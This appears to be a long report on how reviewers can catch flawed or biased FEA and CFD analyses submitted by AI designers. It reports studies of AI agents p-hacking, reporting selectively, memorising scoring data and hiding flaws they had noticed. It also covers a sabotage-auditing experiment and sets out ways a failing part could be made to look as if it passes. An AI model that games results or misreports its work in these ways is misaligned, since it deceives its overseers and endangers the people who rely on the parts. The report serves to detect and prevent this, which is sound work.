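Steady simulations and time-averaged results can hide vibration that might crack a part. Wind past a round pipe sheds swirls from alternate sides, which push the pipe back and forth at a frequency of about 0.2 × speed/diameter, or 20 Hz for a 10 cm pipe in a 10 m/s wind. A steady simulation can produce a symmetrical flow with no sideways force, and averaging an unsteady simulation over time also gives a sideways force near zero. Residuals that stall or oscillate are a common sign of an unsteady flow. The reviewer can compare the shedding frequency with the pipe's natural frequency by hand, and ask for a time-dependent run and the peak force if the two frequencies are close.

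### Settings that skip or soften an impact

Time steps that are too long can miss a peak, much as elements that are too large can. Suppose that a pressure pulse lasts 10 ms, rises and falls like half a sine wave, and peaks at 5 ms. With steps of 4 ms, the solver applies 95% of the peak pressure at 4 ms and 59% at 8 ms. With steps of 10 ms, the pressure is zero at every step, so the solver applies no pulse. Ansys' *Numerical Errors* describes refining the grid or the time step as the most practical way to estimate the error. A reviewer can halve the time step and see whether the peak response changes. It is even quicker to plot the load that the solver applied against the specified one. Even if the solver calculates a peak, it won't appear in the report if it falls between two moments at which the program saves results.

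Crash and drop simulations usually need extremely short time steps, because the calculation is stable only if each step is shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. For 1 mm of steel, that is about 0.2 microseconds, so a 50 ms impact takes roughly 250,000 steps. Analysts often speed this up by adding artificial mass to the smallest elements, because sound travels more slowly in a denser material. Making an element 100 times denser allows steps ten times as long. A little extra mass in a few elements does no harm, but a struck panel made much heavier will move and bend less than the real one. Extra mass in a falling object makes the impact more severe by adding energy. The reviewer can compare the model's total mass, including the added mass that the solver normally records, with the mass calculated from the drawings. The location of the extra mass also matters.

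Damping takes energy out of a vibration and lowers the later peaks. When a part vibrates at its natural frequency, the peak response is inversely proportional to the damping, so raising the damping from 1% to 2% of the critical value (the amount that just prevents oscillation) halves the computed stress. The reviewer can compare physical damping with measurements on similar structures. Numerical damping has no physical counterpart, but an energy balance helps to reveal it, because the energy of an impact has to reappear as movement, deformation, friction or known damping. If a large share has gone into artificial terms, the peak stresses are probably too low.

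### What the standards ask for

Verification standards cover most of these problems but leave many decisions to the analyst. The stated purpose of the ASME *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019) is to provide a common language, a conceptual framework and general guidance. ASME's standard for fluids and heat transfer, which ASME (2026) summarises, explains how to quantify a model's accuracy by comparing its results with test data at a particular point. This is of limited use for a new, untested part. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) published its CFD guide in 1998, and NASA still lists it among its examples of recommended practice.

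NASA's standard for models used in critical decisions, NASA (2024), is more demanding about records. It requires the responsible team to verify and validate the model, record the acceptance criteria, and report error messages, broken assumptions and known defects to the people making the decision. The team must also report the analysts' qualifications and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the standard only recommends estimating numerical error, including error from a coarse mesh, and it does not require technical reviews or set a minimum level of credibility. It requires a statement about uncertainty, but the team may state clearly that no estimate is available. NASA (2026), a later handbook, gives guidance on applying the standard.

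A biased analyst could meet the formal requirements by reporting a mesh study for a quantity that converges easily, such as the overall deflection, and leaving out the stress at the critical joint. Even a perfect mesh study would not expose a support that was modeled incorrectly. An AI designer can produce all the required paperwork in minutes, so complete records are weaker evidence of care than they used to be.

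The standards are still useful to a reviewer. Under NASA's rules, a missing error estimate should be visible to the decision-maker, who can refuse to rely on the result. An analyst who reports results from three meshes makes specific claims that someone can test by rerunning the simulation on one of them. For some problems, the analyst can also supply a guaranteed error bound that takes little computation to check.

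The strictest rules apply to academic papers. The Journal of Fluids Engineering will not consider a paper without systematic testing of numerical error, though it accepts that many practical calculations will still use first-order methods on a single mesh. A client could write a similar rule into the contract for a safety-critical part. The reviewer would choose the quantities and locations for the mesh study, and the designer would use at least three meshes with a ratio above 1.3 and hand over all the model files. The contract could also require the design to pass at the upper end of the error band. The part with a computed stress of 200 MPa would then have a utilisation of 0.98 × 1.0625 = 1.04, so the designer would have to make it stronger or show with a finer mesh that it passes.

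## How can correct results be reported so that they mislead?

Even when the model is right and the mesh is fine enough, someone has to reduce the solver's output to a few numbers and pictures. Wilke's bracket model has 171,504 nodes, and a summary might quote the stress at one of them. An AI designer could pick a value that makes a failing part appear to pass, without changing or inventing any number. Reviewers can catch most of these choices by checking the raw results, usually without rerunning the solver.

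### Choosing what to measure, and where

The 6 m steel beam with hinged ends has a utilisation of 1.09. An AI designer could solve it perfectly and still report any of these stresses:

| Reported stress | Moment | Value | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the beam | 90 kNm | 257 MPa | 1.09 |
| Highest at a section a quarter of the way along | 67.5 kNm | 193 MPa | 0.82 |
| Average along the bottom edge | 60 kNm | 171 MPa | 0.73 |

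If the requirement is that stress must not exceed the steel's yield strength anywhere in the part, only the peak stress shows whether the design meets it. To check, the reviewer can ask for the highest stress in the part and where it occurs.

Reporting an average is legitimate if the limit was written for averages. Pressure-vessel codes, for example, limit the average stress through the wall, but that limit is lower than the one for stresses that include local bending. The reviewer therefore needs to check which kind of stress the limit applies to.

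Percentiles leave out the worst values. The stent researchers scored designs by the 90th percentile of the crown strains, which is reasonable for comparing designs, but a real stent can crack at a single crown. A percentile can also depend on the mesh. Suppose that 150 of a part's 10,000 elements, or 1.5%, are above the stress limit, so the 99th percentile fails. If the designer adds 10,000 elements in a lightly loaded corner, the share drops to 0.75% and the 99th percentile passes, although the part is the same. The reviewer can ask for the peak and for the volume of material above the limit, which doesn't depend on how many elements the corner has.

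### Smoothed stresses and excluded regions

Neighbouring elements usually give different stresses at the node they share, and many programs average these values before plotting them. If four elements give 260, 240, 180 and 160 MPa at a node, the plot shows 210 MPa, which is below a limit of 235 MPa even though two of the four values are above it. On a good mesh, the average is often closer to the truth than any single value, but a spread of 100 MPa at one node means that the mesh there is too coarse to show whether the stress is within the limit. The reviewer can switch the averaging off and ask for a finer mesh wherever the values at a node differ widely.

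Averaging stress across a joint between two materials gives the wrong value. Steel is about three times as stiff as aluminium, so if a bonded strip of both stretches by 0.1%, the stress is 210 MPa in the steel and 70 MPa in the aluminium. A plot that averages across the joint shows 140 MPa, a third too low for the steel. Plotting each material separately shows the difference.

An analyst is sometimes right to exclude a region, such as a perfectly sharp inner corner, where the computed stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined. But the peak at the edge of a round hole is real. If a hole in a wide plate has a radius of 10 mm, excluding a 5 mm ring around it as an "artefact" would halve the reported peak, from 3 times the stress far away to 1.5 times. A mesh study can distinguish the two kinds of peak, because the stress at the hole settles as the mesh is refined.

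Even a justified exclusion leaves the material inside the excluded region unchecked. A common fatigue method for welds solves this with a fixed rule. The analyst reads the stress at 0.4 and 1.0 plate thicknesses from the edge of the weld and extends a straight line through the two readings back to the edge. Readings of 180 and 150 MPa give 200 MPa at the edge. Because the distances are fixed, the analyst can't choose convenient ones.

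### Moments in time, colours and envelopes

When hot steam enters a thick, cold steel pipe, the inner surface heats up first and tries to expand, but the cooler metal around it holds it back. The stress at the surface is roughly

σ = EαΔT/(1 − ν)

where E is the stiffness (200,000 MPa), α is the expansion per degree (0.000012), ν is Poisson's ratio (0.3), and ΔT is how much hotter the surface is than the wall on average. If ΔT reaches 60 °C in the first minutes, the stress is about 206 MPa. An hour later ΔT may be 5 °C and the stress 17 MPa. A picture of the final state would be accurate but would miss the moment that matters. The reviewer should ask for a graph of the highest stress in the part over the whole run.

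Colour scales can hide a failure without anyone intending it. Many programs automatically set the scale to run from the lowest value to the highest. If a sharp corner reaches 2,000 MPa and the scale has nine equal bands, each band covers about 222 MPa. The limit of 235 MPa and the beam's 257 MPa then have the same colour, near the bottom of the scale. Redrawing the plot with the limit at the top of the scale, and a separate colour for everything above it, makes the failure visible.

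An envelope combines several load cases by showing the worst result from each. Suppose a slender roof bar carries 100 kN of tension under snow and 80 kN of compression when wind lifts the roof. It can resist 150 kN in tension but buckles at 60 kN, so its utilisation is 0.67 under snow and 1.33 under wind. An envelope that leaves out the wind case shows a pass. An envelope that includes both cases but keeps only the largest force also shows a pass, because it drops the 80 kN compression. The reviewer can compare the cases in the envelope with the required list, and calculate the utilisation for each case before picking the highest.

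### Reporting one run out of many

An AI designer that needs only minutes per analysis can analyse the same part many times and report only a run that passes. Suppose that the correct utilisation is 1.02, just over the limit of 1, and that small differences between meshes make results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single run then has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is 82%. Reporting only a passing run is misleading, even if that run was done properly, because the report omits the other nine.

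Designers improve a part by trial and error, so it's normal for them to run many analyses and pick the best of ten designs. But analysing the same design with ten models and reporting only the most favourable result is selective reporting. FIGG's unused models of the Florida bridge show that this can happen without any sign of bad intent. The reviewer should ask how many times the AI designer analysed the final geometry and what each run gave.

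### Experiments on AI analysts

Statisticians call the same problem p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives the desired result. Several research teams have tested whether AI agents do this. The tests involve statistics and machine learning rather than FEA or CFD, but the researchers could record the analyses that the agents left out of their reports.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. For the question of whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, half of the agents were prompted with an anti-immigration view and half with a pro-immigration view, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one to report. The researchers ran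 20 agents per belief on each of four questions.

In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as the agents tried more of the models that suited their side, and the final choice widened the gap. On immigration, the gap reached 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even in data shuffled to remove any real link.

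The final reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, a majority of a three-person expert panel passed 31. Both the AI and the experts judged a summary of the chosen analysis and did not see the other 99.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) varied the prompts given to AI agents across 4,946 runs on three datasets, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that could read each agent's full transcript rejected more than half of the runs in which the prompt asked for confirmation, compared with just over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Merely describing the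 hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect.

An AI agent can report a different conclusion from nearly the same results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told two coding agents to try defensible alternative analyses and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Anthropic's Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without this instruction and in 18 of 20 with it. Yet its estimates hardly changed. The share that was significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance.

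The instruction changed how Claude Code went from estimates to a verdict. In half of the ordinary runs, Claude Code's conclusion cited a rule from its own plan, such as requiring four of six results to be significant. With the instruction, only two conclusions did. The instruction had little effect on OpenAI's Codex, whose supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, a stated belief alone did not shift either agent's estimates, which seems to contradict Miao and colleagues' result. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the contradiction. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one headline result out of 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models an agent had run. The two studies also used different AI models.

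In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data on a job programme that had no effect. They asked for a compelling, defensible finding without specifying what it should be. A valid test would find a statistically significant effect in about 5% of such datasets, but the agents reported a significant effect in 54 to 98% of cases. This is probably the closest parallel to an AI designer told simply to deliver a part that passes.

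The software around the model can also cause selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning studies and write the papers. Such a system should choose its best experiment from the training and validation scores and keep the test score for a final check. The researchers gave each system five experiments and swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the worst experiment in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. The scoring step had access to the test results, and the researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering measures.

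Not every AI agent selects favourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code from two long projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

### What carries over to engineering

The limits of reading a report also apply to engineering. A report can describe a sound mesh, sensible supports and a correct stress, and still present only the most favourable of ten runs. Similarly to the Claude Code result, an AI designer could list every stress correctly and then call the part "acceptable" because nobody had defined the term.

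The wording of the request probably matters too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) warns that asking an agent to verify that results reproduce, rather than to report what the code produces, can push it to look for agreement. A client who asks an AI designer to show that a bracket passes makes the same mistake.

Statistical analysis differs from engineering simulation mainly because of random sampling. A statistician's data are usually a sample, so even a perfect analysis sometimes finds an effect that isn't there. A solver given the same input produces practically the same output each time, and a beam with given loads and supports has one correct stress. Engineers can still honestly disagree about matters such as joint stiffness or turbulence, but a finer mesh or a physical test can settle many disputes that would stay open in social science.

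A single bad result also matters more in engineering, because a part has to survive every load case. A reviewer can't treat one failing case as an outlier, however many others pass. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among all the defensible analyses of the same data. This is more useful for uncertain assumptions than for load cases. If only 5 of 100 reasonable ways of modelling a support give a utilisation as low as the reported one, the AI designer should have to justify its choice.

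Gunsilius and colleagues correct for selection by replaying the agent on random subsets of the data. If the agent picks an analysis twice as often when its result looks favourable as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. A bridge part can't be resampled this way, but a client could give the AI designer the same part with a looser stress limit. If the designer then averages the stresses differently or excludes fewer regions, the limit has probably influenced its post-processing. This idea is untested, and a designer might also have good reasons to analyse a part more carefully when the margin is small.

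### Deciding what counts before the first run

The client and reviewer can prevent many of these problems by writing down in advance which quantity to check, where and when to read it, how to average it, which load cases and exclusions apply, and what value counts as failure. For the beam, they need only write that the highest bending stress anywhere in the steel, without averaging between elements, must not exceed 235 MPa in any listed load case. Any later change needs a date and a reason.

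Preregistration, in which scientists commit to an analysis in advance, normally works because the data don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that it fails when researchers use a language model to classify their data, because they can try out the model as often as they like before committing. The paper proposes fixing the procedure first and then using the next suitable model released. In the paper's tests, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next.

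An AI designer can try several reporting rules and propose the one that makes its design look best, so the client or reviewer should write the rule. They could also wait until the design is final to tell the AI one of their choices, such as the sections at which they will read the forces, since a sound design should pass at any section.

A fixed rule covers only the failures its writers anticipated. For example, a limit on stress doesn't reveal buckling. Specifying the quantity to estimate also leaves the choice of model open. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity, but their agents still disagreed, sometimes even on whether the effect was positive or negative. An agent can also exploit a fixed target. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents lowered its error score by any available means, including memorising the data used to score it.

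### Keeping a record of every run

To find unreported runs, the reviewer needs a log that the AI designer cannot edit. The program that launches the solver should write it, and each entry should include the input files, the software version and the results, even if the run crashed or someone stopped it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly requires a record complete enough to reconstruct the run, which rules out a screenshot or a selected transcript. The *Autoresearch* project saved every experiment as a separate version of the code. For each fixed input, it also published a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

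The reviewer can then list all runs of the final geometry and ask about any that failed.

Two studies suggest that misleading reports are much easier to catch with logs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 records of AI agents working on tasks such as chip design. Only 16 to 29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. Luo and colleagues, who studied the paper-writing systems, had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Even then, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the flaw.

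A log covers only the runs made on the logged system. An AI designer with access to another computer could try out its models there first, so the client should let it run simulations only on the logged system. Even this doesn't rule out selection, because the designer can work out the result for a part as simple as the beam without a solver. The log also doesn't include load cases that nobody ran or show why the designer preferred one run to another.

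### Taking the numbers from the raw results

The reviewer can avoid the AI designer's post-processing by extracting the numbers from the raw result files. A short script can find the highest stress across all elements, load cases and saved times. The reviewer should write this script, or at least not use the designer's.

File size is not a problem for an ordinary static analysis. Six stress components at each of the 171,504 nodes in Wilke's bracket take up about 8 MB per load case. An impact simulation of a model that size, with 250,000 time steps, would need about 2 TB if the solver saved every step. The client can instead require the solver to record the highest stress each element reaches during the run, which adds only one number per element.

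This check also catches invented numbers, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found in some papers written by AI agents. It works only if the files came from the solver and belong to the reported design. To test this, the reviewer can compare the files' hashes with those in the log, or rerun one load case from the supplied input and see whether the results match.

However, a reviewer can't detect a wrong support from the raw results. If the AI designer modeled the ends of the beam as clamped when they aren't, the reviewer's own script will still show that the beam passes.

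## How often do reviewers find deliberately planted flaws?

Reviewers who work from the author's own files usually miss deliberately planted flaws. The best measurement comes from AI research, where *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* tested people who knew that sabotage was likely. Engineering has fewer and simpler tests, and nobody seems to have published one for finite-element models.

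### The auditing experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiment as a game. It chose ten new research questions, such as whether a model can predict how extra training will change another model's behaviour. One researcher answered all ten honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged answers to nine of them, each meant to reach a wrong main conclusion without being noticed. The resulting 22 records contained 33 planted flaws. The organisers classed 17 of these as major because the main conclusion would stay badly distorted until someone corrected them.

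Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of single records. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged. They received the final report, the code, the results, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use AI assistants, rerun the code and try new experiments. Computing costs were unlimited, but the auditors could spend only 90 minutes of their own time on each record. They then estimated the probability of sabotage and made five guesses at how the researcher had done it.

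Most engineering reviewers rarely see a complete log, and they don't start out thinking that sabotage is as likely as not.

The auditors' estimates barely separated sabotaged records from honest ones. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that an auditor was more suspicious in a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record than in one of an honest record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing.

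Auditors also had trouble identifying the specific flaws. They had 155 chances to do so, counting each flaw once for every auditor who could have found it. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of these cases, meaning they described it precisely enough that their proposed fix would work. They partly identified it in another 9% and missed it in 74%. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws (48%).

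An engineering reviewer can reject an analysis after finding one serious flaw. The auditors did somewhat better by that measure, fully identifying at least one major flaw in 17 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records (31%). But in one record, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, and none of the five found the other two. A reviewer who receives a corrected analysis should therefore check all of it again, not just the correction.

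Extra time made little difference. The share of flaws that auditors fully identified rose from 14% after 30 minutes to 17% after 90, and some auditors dropped correct diagnoses they had made earlier. Neither practice nor experience in machine learning showed a clear benefit, although the groups were too small to rule one out.

The researcher who sabotaged the projects knew the honest result before starting, which is an unusual advantage. An AI designer could have the same advantage if it ran the correct model first, but a complete log would show that run. The researcher also had to sabotage every assigned project, which made detection easier than it would be in real life. No human or AI auditor found any flaw in the three sabotaged records that the researcher had rated hardest to catch, two of which were nearly identical. One person did all the sabotage, so detection rates could be quite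 different for another saboteur.

### AI auditors and second opinions

The best AI models probably found more of the flaws than people did, even though the models could not run experiments. The scores in the last two columns include half credit for partial identification.

| Auditor | Flaws fully identified in one audit | Score for one audit | Score for two audits combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 17% | 22% | 34% |
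| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 37% | 45% |

With only ten projects, these differences between people and models could still be chance.

Combining audits helped more than lengthening them. All the human audits of a record together scored 47%. On the major flaws, three 30-minute audits by different people scored 39%, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit. But 13 of the 33 flaws, including five major ones, were not fully identified in any human or AI report.

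These combined scores assume that somebody can pick out the correct diagnoses. That would be hard, because the auditors' wrong suggestions about sabotaged records outnumbered the right ones three to one, and the auditors were only slightly more confident in the right ones. An engineering reviewer can often test whether a suggestion is right, for example by rerunning the model with a different support.

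### Why most alarms would be false

About half of the records in the experiment were sabotaged. If sabotage is much rarer in practice, most alarms will concern honest work. The auditors gave a probability of at least 50% in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones. Suppose that the same rates apply to 10,000 analyses, of which 1% are sabotaged:

True alarms: 100 × 30/55 ≈ 55

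False alarms: 9,900 × 17/49 ≈ 3,435

Share of alarms that are true: 55 / (55 + 3,435) ≈ 1.6%

Passing the audit provides little reassurance either. Of the 6,510 analyses that pass, 45 would be sabotaged, so a pass lowers the chance of sabotage only from 1% to 0.7%.

Requiring stronger suspicion before flagging a case doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 70%, the auditors would have flagged 12 of the 55 sabotaged cases and 10 of the 49 honest ones, nearly the same rate. For half of their alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the auditors could flag only about one in 180 honest analyses.

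The calculation is less discouraging for a reviewer who only wants to know whether an analysis is wrong, because honest errors are much more common than 1%. In NILIM's two samples of Japanese buildings, 13% and 24% had errors in their calculations. If a general check for errors had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the auditors, between 19% and 33% of its alarms would be true. Reviewers would still waste a lot of work on false alarms, which matters when deciding which analyses deserve a full audit.

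### Sixteen damaged flow simulations

A test in CFD produced a much higher detection rate. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and runs flow simulations, and uses an image-reading AI model to inspect pictures of the results before accepting them. To test the inspection, the researchers took four simulations that had passed it, damaged copies of each in four ways, and included an undamaged copy of each.

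| Condition of the simulation | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|
| Requested output missing | 4 of 4 |
| Result far from the value the task demanded | 4 of 4 |
| Output data replaced with zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Run stopped too early | 2 of 4 |
| Undamaged | 4 of 4 |

The model caught 14 of the 16 planted failures, but it also rejected all four undamaged simulations. A reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 16. The researchers explain that the task descriptions for the undamaged copies asked for outputs that the test didn't draw, so the model was right to call them missing. They expect fewer false alarms in normal use, where the system draws more pictures. This is plausible, but the model may also have rejected some damaged copies because outputs were missing, so the test doesn't show that it can tell a good simulation from a bad one.

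Most of the failures were also obvious, such as results files that were missing or full of zeros. A beam with wrongly clamped ends is harder to catch because it produces a smooth, believable stress plot. The two failures the model missed were the closest to this, because a flow that has not yet settled can look finished in a picture. Somasekharan and colleagues recommend an automatic check that the results have stopped changing before they go to the model.

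The inspection also caught a fault that nobody had planted. When air flows over a step, it separates from the floor and reattaches some distance downstream. The system's own post-processing gave exactly the same negative distance for three different turbulence models. The image-reading model flagged the numbers, and the system withheld its ranking of the turbulence models.

### Planted errors in engineering calculations

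Researchers have planted errors in structural calculations since at least the 1980s. In a 1985 survey, *Human error in structural reliability*, practising engineers checked wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, and the calculations contained several errors. In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) compared self-checking, which they studied using student examinations, with independent detailed checks and quick overview checks. They examined how the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience affected the outcome, but the data were limited and the results preliminary.

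In a later experiment, described in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) asked 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, to tune a simulated catapult so its ball landed near a target. The simulation swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms, and nobody told the engineers it contained a mistake. Half changed one setting at a time, and the other half followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differed in four of the seven settings.

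Of the 27 engineers who changed one setting at a time, 14 identified the mistake without a hint, compared with one of the 27 who used the statistical plan. Knowledge of the physics helped, but engineers using the statistical plan would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up the difference. Savoie and Frey argue that people can predict the effect of one change, and notice when the model's result differs, much more easily than they can add up four effects in their heads. The study tested only one mistake in one simple model, but it suggests that how a reviewer uses a model can matter more than expertise.

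AI models do very well at finding planted errors in short problems with exact answers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) planted sign errors in worked truss solutions that showed every step, and asked models to find the first wrong step. The 13 models tested found 90 to 100% of the errors. By contrast, the MarkovSim agent's reviewing model missed a stress with the wrong sign.

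The wording of the request affected how the models judged correct work. When a simulated student insisted that a correct solution was wrong, some models almost always defended the solution, but one rejected half of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself. If a reviewer asks an AI assistant "where is the mistake?", the assistant may therefore report one that doesn't exist.

Models can also detect a flaw without reporting it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) changed one fact in each of 30 mechanics problems so that no valid solution existed. Three recent models each rejected 23 to 28 of the problems, but a model could detect the flaw and still report the problem as solved. Reviewers should therefore read an AI checker's working as well as its verdict.

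Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors that occur in real work. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of database queries, automatic checks stopped at least 70% of each kind of planted error but only 44% of the AI model's own wrong answers. Errors that nobody planted may also be hard to find in engineering solutions. *EngTrace* (2025) reports that, for all but one of the tested models, AI judges accepted 90 to 97% of the incorrect steps they examined.

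For finite-element models, the closest study is *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether AI models could write correct finite-element code on 17 programming tasks. It suggests planting errors to test the checks that the AI models write, but this would test the code rather than the choice of supports and loads.

### What carries over to engineering

Engineers often know roughly what answer to expect, which gives them an advantage over the auditors. Researchers predicted the results of six of the honest research projects beforehand and got only 40% fully right, so a surprising result was weak evidence of sabotage. An engineering reviewer can often estimate the answer by hand, as with the 6 m beam, and check that the forces and heat flows balance. Design codes fix many load factors and material strengths that a researcher would be free to choose, so the reviewer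 can check the values used against the published ones.

Structural engineers catch some errors by comparing results, such as a hand calculation against computer output. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (STRUCTURE magazine, 2006) draws on 87 interview examples of how structural engineers had found, or would find, unreasonable results, and 23 of them used a comparison. The interviews could not cover errors that nobody had noticed.

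These advantages are smaller where the answer depends on specialist judgement, as with the stiffness of a joint or the choice of turbulence model. The reviewer must then, like the auditors, tell sabotage from a questionable but sincere choice of method. Even experts can miss flaws, as several teams of specialists did when they approved the distorted mesh of the Sleipner platform.

The amount of material may also be a problem for reviewers, as it was for Aneha's inspectors. Larger records were not clearly harder to audit in the Redwood experiment, but 12 sabotaged records are too few to show whether size matters.

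An engineering reviewer would therefore probably find more than 17% of the flaws that violate a force balance or contradict a drawing, but might do no better than the auditors on flaws that look like reasonable modelling choices. Engineering firms could test this by planting one flaw in each of several dozen real analyses, mixing these with sound analyses, and giving the full set to reviewers under normal time limits. The firms would need to count both the flaws that reviewers find and the sound analyses that they reject.

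## Can a biased analysis be told from an honest one, and can intent be proved?

A single analysis rarely shows whether its author was biased, because honest experts working on the same problem can disagree by more than a saboteur would need to shift the result. The best evidence of this comes from blind prediction contests, in which teams predict the result of a physical test without seeing the measurements.

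### How far honest experts disagree

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, runs contests to predict how metal parts tear. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) describes a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and an internal cavity, designed to be too complex for a hand calculation. The organisers gave 21 teams scans of the bar and test data for the same steel, then asked them to predict the force at four stages as a machine pulled the bar apart. At 0.25 mm of stretch, 19 teams came within 10% of the measured force. At 1 mm, when the bar was tearing, the measured force was 6.5 kN and the predictions ran from almost zero to 9 kN. Ten teams also gave a range for the force at that stage, but only three of the ranges contained the measured value, and one of the others was 7.741 to 7.758 kN.

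The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a similar contest for CFD, using a model blood pump at six combinations of speed and flow. Participants received the pump's geometry, the blood properties and the measured inflow, and chose their own program, mesh and turbulence model. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) compared the 24 submissions with measurements. Ten got the pressure rise right in all six cases, but none got every quantity right, and many predictions of damage to blood cells were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The participant who predicted blood damage best had overestimated the pressure rise every time, and the researchers suspect that the good match was luck, so a correct final number does not prove that the model is sound.

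Fire is harder still to predict. In 2006 researchers furnished a flat in a Glasgow tower block, asked seven teams to predict how a fire there would develop, and then set the flat alight. *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) reports that flashover, when a whole room catches fire, came after 300 seconds. Nine simulations predicted it at between 80 and 850 seconds, and one more predicted that it would never happen. Chance differences between fires can't explain this spread, because a second fire in an identical flat, with very different ventilation, reached flashover within 10 seconds of the first fire's time.

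Some of the modelling decisions would look suspicious in an analysis supplied by an AI designer. The organisers had burned a replica of the sofa and given everyone the measurements, but some teams rejected those measurements as deficient or too slow. Two simulations used the same published data on a different sofa but ran in different programs, and they predicted flashover at 850 and 290 seconds.

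Experts agree much more closely on familiar problems. Tinoco and Keye's *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* summarises a 2022 workshop at which 18 teams simulated a model airliner. The workshops had used the same aircraft since 2009, so this was hardly a blind test. After the organisers shifted the results to pass through a common point, the teams' curves were almost identical near cruising conditions, but they spread apart at steeper angles, where shock waves make the air separate from the wing. DPW and AePW's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025) lists a working group set up to find the cause. The next workshop was scheduled for June 2026, and the organisers plan to present its key findings in 2027, according to Chwalowski's *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting* (2026).

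The room for hidden bias therefore depends on the problem. For the 6 m steel beam there is almost none, because any competent engineer who treats the ends as hinged gets 257 MPa. For a part that tears, burns or sits in separated flow, honest engineers may disagree on whether it passes.

### Four small choices

A biased analysis doesn't need any choice that looks wrong. Suppose that a bracket has a utilisation of 1.20 and the AI designer makes four modelling choices, each of which lowers it by 7%:

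| Choice | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.20 |
| Give the bolted joint some resistance to turning | 1.12 |
| Spread the load over a wider contact area | 1.04 |
| Count the stiffness of a cover plate | 0.97 |
| Take the vibration allowance from the low end of its published range | 0.90 |

An engineer could defend each of these choices. The 7% effect of each is small compared with the disagreements in the contests and well below the 15 to 20% difference at which EN 1993-1-14 requires the designer to justify a model. A reviewer who considers the choices one at a time may accept all four, but together they lower the utilisation by about 25% (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75), so the reviewer also needs to check their combined effect.

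An honest analyst could also reach the same result by chance. If each choice were equally likely to raise or lower the result by 7%, all four would be favourable one time in 16. The bracket would pass only in that case, because three favourable choices and one unfavourable choice give a result of 1.03.

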